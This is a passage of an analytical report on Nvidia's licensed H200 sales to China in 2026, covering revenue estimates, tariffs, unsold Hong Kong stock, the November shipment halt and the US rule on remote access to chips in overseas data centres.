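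| 26 July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | under 1% of data-centre revenue | $108.0 billion | none |
| 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | $2.4 billion | $130.0 billion | none |

Nvidia said in its May results that it was assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, an explicit exclusion that Futurum Group highlighted in *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* (2026). Nvidia (2026) repeated the sentence word for word in August. It made the same assumption in its November guidance, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing.

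In August, Nvidia gave only an upper limit for its licensed H200 sales to China. On the earnings call of 26 August, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said H200 shipments to customers based in China under US licences amounted to "less than 1% of our total data center revenue" (FactSet, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). In its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, Nvidia (2026) gave the same limit and said it had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments". One per cent of the $89.0 billion in data center revenue is $890 million, enough for about 33,000 H200s at $27,000 each.

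Kress was describing the quarter that had ended a month earlier, on 26 July. The Financial Times reported on 18 August that ByteDance and Tencent had received their chips in recent weeks. The $540 million for the two batches would have been 0.6 per cent of the July quarter's data-centre revenue, so Nvidia could have counted both in that quarter and still stayed under 1 per cent.

The $2.4 billion for the following quarter, which Kress announced on 17 November, was 2.2 per cent of data-centre revenue. Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter works out to about that much every two days. H20 sales just before the April 2025 ban had made up a much larger share, almost 12 per cent of that quarter's data-centre revenue.

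Licensed sales had still grown to at least 2.7 times the July quarter's amount. They also exceeded what Hopper products had earned worldwide in the same quarter of 2025, which was roughly $2 billion according to a summary of that year's results by the software company VectorShift.

These sales are only a small part of Nvidia's reported Chinese revenue. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong brought in $4.6 billion in the April quarter and $7.9 billion in the July quarter, and licensed H200s account for at most $0.9 billion of the July figure. The other $7.0 billion is almost as much as Nvidia earned worldwide from what it calls edge computing, which includes gaming, workstations, cars and robots. Chinese customers are very unlikely to have bought nearly all of that, so the $7.0 billion probably includes data-centre products too.

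Lenovo, a Chinese company that builds servers for customers around the world, may explain some of this. Its purchases count as Chinese revenue even if the final buyer is elsewhere, so the $7.9 billion is a poor guide to how many AI chips reached China.

### Why the guidance left China out

Leaving a product out of its guidance does not mean Nvidia expects no revenue from it. Nvidia records revenue when a customer takes control of the goods, whether or not it had forecast the sale. Any H200s it delivered between 27 July and 26 August therefore already counted towards the October quarter when it published guidance that assumed no such sales.

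Leaving the China revenue out of its August guidance protected Nvidia from a risk it could not control. The guidance had a margin of 2 per cent, or $2.16 billion, either way. If Nvidia had included $2.4 billion from China and Beijing had then refused the imports, revenue would have fallen below the range even if every other sale had gone as planned. Kress attributed the exclusion to "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty".

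Fortune reported in August 2025 that Nvidia had also left the H20 out of its forecast, even though some Chinese customers had received licences. The two exclusions were a poor guide to sales. H20 sales then came to almost nothing, while the H200 brought in $2.4 billion.

Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter was $7.8 billion above the midpoint of its guidance, and licensed Hopper sales to China accounted for only 31 per cent of that difference. Without those sales, revenue would have been $113.4 billion, still more than $3 billion above the top of the guidance range.

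Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had stopped shipping and that its November guidance excluded China. Only the halt was new, since the guidance had also excluded China in May and August.

### How many chips $2.4 billion represents

$2.4 billion works out to $120,000 for each of the 20,000 chips reported in August, more than four times the $27,000 that Reuters' sources gave. Nvidia has not published its H200 price for China, but the Reuters figure can be checked against Kress's statement in August that Nvidia's potential revenue from a gigawatt of data-centre capacity had been about $18 billion with Hopper.

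Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. If the gigawatt covers only the servers, it can power about 784,000 chips, and Nvidia earns about $23,000 for each. If it also covers an extra 50 per cent for cooling and electrical losses, it can power about 523,000 chips, at about $34,400 each. Both dollar amounts include the networking equipment that Nvidia sells with the chips, and the Reuters price falls between them.

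| Basis for the price | Revenue per H200 | Chips in $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $18 billion per gigawatt, servers only | $23,000 | 105,000 |
| Reuters' sources, January 2026 | $27,000 | 89,000 |
| $18 billion per gigawatt, with cooling and losses | $34,400 | 70,000 |
| Only the 20,000 chips reported in August | $120,000 | 20,000 |

Nvidia probably sold between 70,000 and 105,000 chips in the quarter. Reuters reported in November that "several" internet companies had about 10,000 each, which suggests 30,000 to 50,000 on the mainland. At $27,000 each, the $2.4 billion would cover about 89,000 chips, leaving 39,000 to 59,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia has not broken the $2.4 billion down by buyer, product or destination, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

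More companies may have received a batch than the press reported. The total of 89,000 is almost nine batches of 10,000, and Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy. If so, Reuters' "several" would have to mean nearly all the licensed buyers. The total is also less than half of 200,000, the possible upper limit on Beijing's approvals that The Information reported in July.

Another possibility is that Chinese companies bought chips and left them in Hong Kong. Nvidia includes Hong Kong in its figures for China, and its revenue does not depend on whether the buyer later gets import approval for the mainland. It would also count chips sold to a distributor that was still waiting to deliver them. Such sales would fill the gap if they covered only 7 to 10 per cent of the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong.

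Sales of complete systems would explain only part of the revenue. AsiaOne quotes Kress as referring to "data centre products", which could include whole servers and the boards that hold eight chips, and these cost more than the chips alone. But 20,000 chips fill 2,500 servers, so Nvidia would have had to receive $960,000 for each server. That is more than the 6 million yuan (about $860,000) that unofficial sellers were asking in October, at the height of the shortage. Nvidia had little reason to charge approved customers more than unofficial sellers were asking, and Kress said the sales reduced Nvidia's profit margin, which would be unlikely at such high prices.

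The phrase could also cover the H20, a Hopper product that needs a licence. The H20 is weaker and presumably cheaper, so any H20 sales would mean the total covers more chips.

The gap is larger if Nvidia shipped the ByteDance and Tencent batches before 26 July, because those batches would then belong to the earlier quarter and the whole $2.4 billion would have come from other chips. Those chips could have shipped in September and October, since the Financial Times reported in August that other companies could soon receive batches of a similar size.

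The most likely explanation is that there were additional buyers and that some chips were sold into Hong Kong. This does not assume an unusual price, and both parts are consistent with what the newspapers' sources described. The split between the two is unknown, so the number of H200s in use on the mainland cannot be calculated from the revenue figure.

### The unsold stock

If Hong Kong really held 600,000 H200s in early November, Nvidia probably still owned most of them. Its licensed sales in the July and October quarters totaled less than $3.3 billion, which is at most about 122,000 chips at $27,000 each. Nvidia had therefore not recorded a sale for at least 478,000 of the chips in Hong Kong.

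Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of the year because, it said, demand for the chip had diminished. The charge covered losses on unsold goods and on contracts to buy parts it no longer needed. A company normally values unsold goods in its accounts at what they cost, but it must record a loss as soon as it no longer expects to sell them for that much.

According to Nvidia, the charge came before the first licensed shipments. Those began after mid-May, and companies usually make such adjustments when they close a quarter's books, so Nvidia probably took the charge in the quarter to 26 April. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, had announced in March that Nvidia was restarting H200 production. The company may therefore have added to its orders and written some of them off within weeks.

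The $0.4 billion loss was less than a tenth of the $4.5 billion charge Nvidia had taken on the H20 a year earlier. It was also small relative to the stock of H200s, which the Financial Times put at about 500,000 in August. Nvidia does not publish the cost of making an H200, but its gross margin across all products was about 75 per cent. If the H200 had the same margin before any tariff, each chip cost about $6,750 to make, and the loss would equal the cost of about 59,000 chips.

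Nvidia evidently expected to recover the cost of the rest, and nothing in its November results suggests that this had changed. Writing off 478,000 chips at $6,750 each would have cost $3.2 billion and cut the October quarter's margin by 2.8 percentage points. Nvidia had forecast a margin of 74.0 per cent and reported 74.8 per cent.

The guidance for the next quarter also suggests that Nvidia did not expect a large write-off. In August Kress expected the margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent because memory had become expensive. In November, after Nvidia had stopped shipping to China, its guidance was still 71 to 72 per cent. A large write-off would have lowered that figure unless unexpected savings elsewhere had offset it. Nvidia may have planned to sell the chips to other customers, or it may have held fewer than Reuters' sources believed.

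### What the tariff did to the profit

Nvidia bore the full cost of the 25 per cent tariff. It said it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" to its customers and did not expect to do so on later sales.

Nvidia counts tariffs as part of the cost of its goods, so the $2.4 billion is revenue before the duty is deducted. The table shows how the duty affects one sale, again assuming the chip costs $6,750 to make. The last column allows for an import value below the final selling price, since customs charges the duty on the value declared at the border.

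| Per H200 | No duty | Duty on the full price | Duty on half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling price | $27,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Cost of making it (assumed) | $6,750 | $6,750 | $6,750 |
| Duty | none | $6,750 | $3,375 |
| Gross profit | $20,250 | $13,500 | $16,875 |
| Gross margin | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |

Kress told investors in August that the Hopper shipments were "dilutive to corporate gross margins", meaning they earned less per dollar of revenue than Nvidia's other products. The table is consistent with her statement, but she did not say how large the effect was or attribute it to the tariff. At a 50 per cent margin, $2.4 billion of sales would have lowered Nvidia's overall margin by about half a percentage point.

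The accounting may have made the first shipments look more profitable than they were. If Nvidia had already written down the chips it sold, most of their cost had been counted in the earlier charge, so the sale would show a higher profit. The shipments still reduced Nvidia's margin, which suggests that the duty was heavy, the price was low, or few of the chips had been written down.

The sales were still worthwhile. A 50 per cent margin on $2.4 billion is $1.2 billion in gross profit, three times the inventory charge but only about 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's total gross profit for the quarter.

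The duty on the October quarter's sales would come to $600 million if importers had declared the full price. The US government's actual receipts could be lower if importers declared less, or much higher, because the duty is owed whether or not a Chinese customer ever takes the chip. If the unsold chips in Hong Kong had passed through the United States, Nvidia had paid duty on those too, up to $3.2 billion on 478,000 of them. An importer adds this duty to the cost of its inventory and reports it as an expense only when it sells the goods or writes them down.

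### Other uses for the factories

Nvidia could not make enough chips for its customers outside China. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the next financial year, but that she expected growth of only about 70 per cent because supply was short. Huang said sales would be "a lot higher" without that limit, according to FactSet. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, and to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer.

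Under these conditions, making more H200s for China would have taken up TSMC production lines that Nvidia could use for Blackwell. H200s also need a large amount of fast memory, and Kress said its price had risen more than Nvidia expected. Customers elsewhere were waiting for newer products, and selling to them involved no Chinese tariff or risk of a blocked import. The US licence conditions on factory capacity also discouraged making more H200s for China.

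Nvidia had already used the manufacturing capacity for the finished H200s, and a Hopper chip cannot be turned into a Blackwell chip. This also helps explain how the company could write off H200 parts during a shortage. Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 H200s in December 2025, far more than it sold to China by October, so the licensed sales could have come entirely from stock. In that case, other customers lost only the chance to buy those same H200s.

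That chance had some value. FactSet quotes Kress as saying that Nvidia's computing products were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve", which suggests that there was still demand for older chips. If Nvidia sold an H200 to China for $27,000 and paid duty on the full price, it kept $20,250 before the cost of making the chip. It would have kept the same amount by selling the chip at a 25 per cent discount for use in an American data centre exempt from the tariff. Selling to such a data centre was less attractive for chips already in Hong Kong, because Nvidia could not get the duty back.

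## Nvidia's halt to shipments, November and December 2026

On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and reported its highest sales of them. Colette Kress, who had been interim chief executive for five days, told analysts on the earnings call about the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales. She added that the next quarter's guidance included no such products, "and we are no longer shipping" them to China. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, she said Nvidia had no current plans for further shipments but did not explain why or say whether the halt would be permanent.

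Kress's statement was narrower than some of the headlines about it, such as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). She spoke of licensed Hopper data-centre products, which do not include the RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies had ordered by the million and that need no licence. US export rules count Hong Kong as China, so the chips held there already counted as shipped, and her statement leaves unclear whether Nvidia would still hand them over to buyers.

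### From Huang's resignation to the earnings call

Nvidia had started to limit its exposure to China before its leadership changed. By 7 November it had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). These companies buy Nvidia chips and rent them out, often to Chinese AI developers.

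The US Commerce Department had been investigating one company in that business, Megaspeed of Singapore, since 2024. The investigation began after the department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A month later US and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its then chief executive.

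The Justice Department then asked Commerce for the case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), citing the New York Times, described a continuing criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that the company is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips. Moving restricted chips to China without a licence was a crime, but renting them to Chinese users from abroad was generally legal until November 2026. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

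Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November amid allegations of extramarital affairs, including one with Megaspeed's former chief executive, an alleged Chinese spy. Singapore announced the same day that it would not prosecute the former Megaspeed executive but had barred her from the country, Caixin reported. Kress took over from Huang on an interim basis while remaining chief financial officer.

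The US government released its rule on remote access to chips on Monday 16 November. The next day, hours before its earnings call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Harvey Jones, the new chairman, said on the call that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", Bloomberg reported. He also said the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

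Nvidia's shares rose more than 4 per cent in late trading despite the halt, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Kress had just raised her forecast of revenue growth for the next financial year from 70 per cent to 75 per cent.

### How Chinese companies used chips abroad

The new rule dealt with remote access to Nvidia's chips, a separate route from the licensed H200 sales. Export controls traditionally apply when goods or software cross a border, which doesn't happen when a company rents time on a computer in another country. BIS said in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent a Blackwell chip in Malaysia,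 even though shipping the same chip to the company in Shenzhen would have required a licence.

Chinese companies made heavy use of this. Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia by late 2025. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, reported that a year later giant data centres in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, were a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. The newspaper called this a "backdoor". Parekh objected that the US government had itself chosen most of this system.

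The history supports Parekh. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it with anything comparable for eighteen months. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that by late August 2026 officials were considering limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres. The plan for the November rule therefore predated the scandal at Nvidia, though the scandal may have sped it up.

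### What the rule of 16 November requires

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS had eased H200 sales in January, but officials outside the bureau were now setting policy on Chinese access to chips.

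The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips rather than their rental. Anyone who exports a covered chip, or transfers it within a country, needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre providing "a significant volume of computing power" to companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, so ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

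The control covers chips in the control-list entry that BIS based on total processing performance (TPP) in 2023, and servers that contain those chips. This includes the H200 and Blackwell chips. The H20 scores too low for that entry, so it appears to fall outside this control.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. For example, a data centre in Johor that had bought 2,000 B200s for Malaysian customers could rent 300 of them to ByteDance and stay below the threshold, at 10.8 million TPP. Renting out 500 would provide 18 million TPP and require a licence, even though the chips had not moved. Morrison Foerster points out that such a change of use counts even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale.

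The threshold still allows 757 H200s, which could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months at 40 per cent of peak speed. An operator cannot get around the limit by spreading chips over connected buildings, because the rule counts data centres that share work and data as one system. Unconnected sites apparently count separately, and they can run models for users even though they are of little use for a single training run. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the chip research firm's work, says that Chinese laboratories may now train at home and run inference abroad.

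Data-centre operators and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Foreign chip factories have a similar duty. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows its users. ByteDance and Alibaba depend on such systems. An operator that relies on the exemption will need a way to tell whether a customer's chips are ranking videos or training a language model, because the same hardware can do both.

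Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can finish by 21 December if they meet certain conditions. The rule may also cause trouble for earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users, because it makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about their legality. Many of those projects presumably relied on the position BIS took in 2009.

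The table compares how BIS reviews applications for chips that Chinese companies would use. The last row covers only the new control on remote access. Shipping the chips to Malaysia now also needs a licence, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent.

| Chips and place | Who runs the data centre | Review of applications |
|---|---|---|
| H200s in mainland China or Hong Kong | Chinese company | Case by case since January 2026 |
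| Blackwell chips in mainland China or Hong Kong | Chinese company | Presumption of denial |
| Either chip in Malaysia | Chinese-owned company | Presumption of denial |
| Either chip in Malaysia, rented to Chinese companies above the threshold | Another company | Case by case since November 2026 |

Under the written rules, a Chinese company now has a better chance of renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia than of owning them there. But with case-by-case review, BIS can still refuse every application.

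### Whether the rule reaches Hong Kong

The new control applies to data centres "wherever located", so it reaches H200s in Hong Kong. Its effect depends on who runs them. It adds little for a Chinese company that bought H200s under a licence and operates them itself, because the US has already reviewed the buyer, the site and the remote users. That would change if BIS decided that the existing licence does not cover the new control.

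It matters more for chips that still belong to Nvidia or a distributor. Because Hong Kong has so few suitable data centres, an obvious way to use the stock would be to supply it to a local operator that rents computing power to several mainland companies. If the operator provided those companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, supplying the chips would require a licence for that use. The recommender exemption would not remove the older requirement for a licence to send an H200 to China.

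The November rule left the H200 policy in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security had moved H200 sales to case-by-case review in January, and the rule's summary of changes mentions neither that policy nor the licences issued under it. The rule therefore did not take away a licensed buyer's permission, but the buyer could no longer count on Nvidia to deliver.

Kress spoke only for Nvidia. AMD's MI325X qualifies for the same case-by-case review as the H200, and BIS's approvals up to May included AMD chips.

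### Reactions in Asia

China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The warning was about the rule, not Nvidia's halt. Beijing had itself kept most H200s out of China, so protesting the halt would have been awkward.

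Chinese buyers also reacted more strongly to the remote-access rule than to the halt. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, complained about the rule the day after Nvidia's earnings call. The rule and the halt made each other worse for these companies, because losing rented chips abroad made H200s at home more valuable for training when Nvidia had just stopped shipping them.

AIAIAI.FYI reported on 5 December that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That is more than five times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the October quarter. The comparison is loose, because cloud contracts can run for years and only part of the money would have gone to Nvidia. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, warned in *美國緊縮晶片出口管制 亞洲AI資料中心投資恐踩煞車* (2026) that the rule could slow investment in data centres across Asia.

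### Huang's return

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, eleven days after he resigned and six days after Jones ruled out his return. The board said it had heard from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). President Trump called it "the correct and proper decision". Kress went back to being only chief financial officer.

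Hours later the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The listing also covered six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, some of which are Megaspeed subsidiaries. Exporters now need a licence to sell these companies anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

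The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) noted that the department did not say any of them had done so. Malaysia's government warned local data-centre operators not to deal with the listed companies, according to DIGITIMES's *Megaspeed等7家遭美列黑名單 馬來西亞收緊資料中心監管* (2026). The government had reason to be careful because the November rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

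Huang had lobbied for the H200 sales for months. In April, according to Technopolis News, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". His return therefore raised the possibility that Nvidia would resume shipments. But on 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags*, published by SemiAnalysis, that "the status quo is not coming back". They saw suppliers and investors pulling back from anything related to China and expected Congress to pass more restrictions.

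SemiAnalysis also said its data showed that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Licensed sales up to October totaled at most about 122,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Those would draw about 156 megawatts in Nvidia's standard servers, or 233 with cooling and electrical losses. If SemiAnalysis is right, China had obtained six to ten times as much Nvidia computing capacity, measured by power, as it bought through the licensed trade. Nvidia's halt stopped the licensed trade, which was the smaller source of chips and the one the US government could inspect and tax.

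### Why Nvidia may have stopped

Nvidia has not confirmed a reason for the halt, so every explanation rests on circumstantial evidence. Kress did not say when the last shipment took place. Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October, and she spoke on 17 November. If shipments stopped in late October, neither Huang's resignation nor the new rule can have caused the halt.

Beijing's restrictions are the simplest explanation for the halt. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in early November because China would not approve large imports, so there was little point in sending more. But those restrictions had been in place all year, and Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products despite them. Its licensed sales were also well below the 200,000-chip limit that Beijing was reportedly considering in July. The restrictions would explain a complete stop only if Beijing had tightened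 them in the autumn or set the real limit much lower, and there is no good evidence that it did either.

Political pressure in the United States fits the timing better. Within a week Nvidia had lost its chief executive, created a committee on export controls and announced the halt. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that the decision came amid heightened scrutiny of the company's sales to China. Caixin judged that the new management was clearly more cautious about the Chinese market than Huang had been. Congress was also considering three bills on chip exports. Nvidia had little revenue to lose by giving up these sales, since even another $2.4 billion would have been less than 2 per cent of the $130 billion it forecast for the next quarter.

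This explanation also has a weakness, because Nvidia was already being cautious under Huang when it demanded that cloud companies earn most of their revenue outside China. However, that demand concerned Chinese access through other countries, and Huang had continued to defend the direct sales. He could reverse the halt if it was mainly a choice by the interim management, but if it was a response to Congress, he has as much reason to keep it as Kress had to start it.

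The new rule may have led Nvidia to pause shipments, but the only evidence for this is that it came out a day before Kress spoke. The rule did not change the policy on direct H200 sales to China, which already needed licences. Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of chips in Hong Kong, however, and might have wanted its lawyers to work out which data centres would trigger the new control before it delivered any more. That would explain a temporary halt better than a permanent one.

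Nvidia also had better uses for its factory capacity than making H200s for China, so it could bear the loss of those sales. But that doesn't explain well why it refused to ship chips that already existed.

Pressure at home is the most likely of these causes, perhaps combined with Beijing's restrictions, which had made the trade small enough to give up. The US government may also have privately asked Nvidia to stop. Nvidia told investors within days when Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, so it would probably have disclosed a formal order to stop shipping the H200, but an informal request might have left no public trace.
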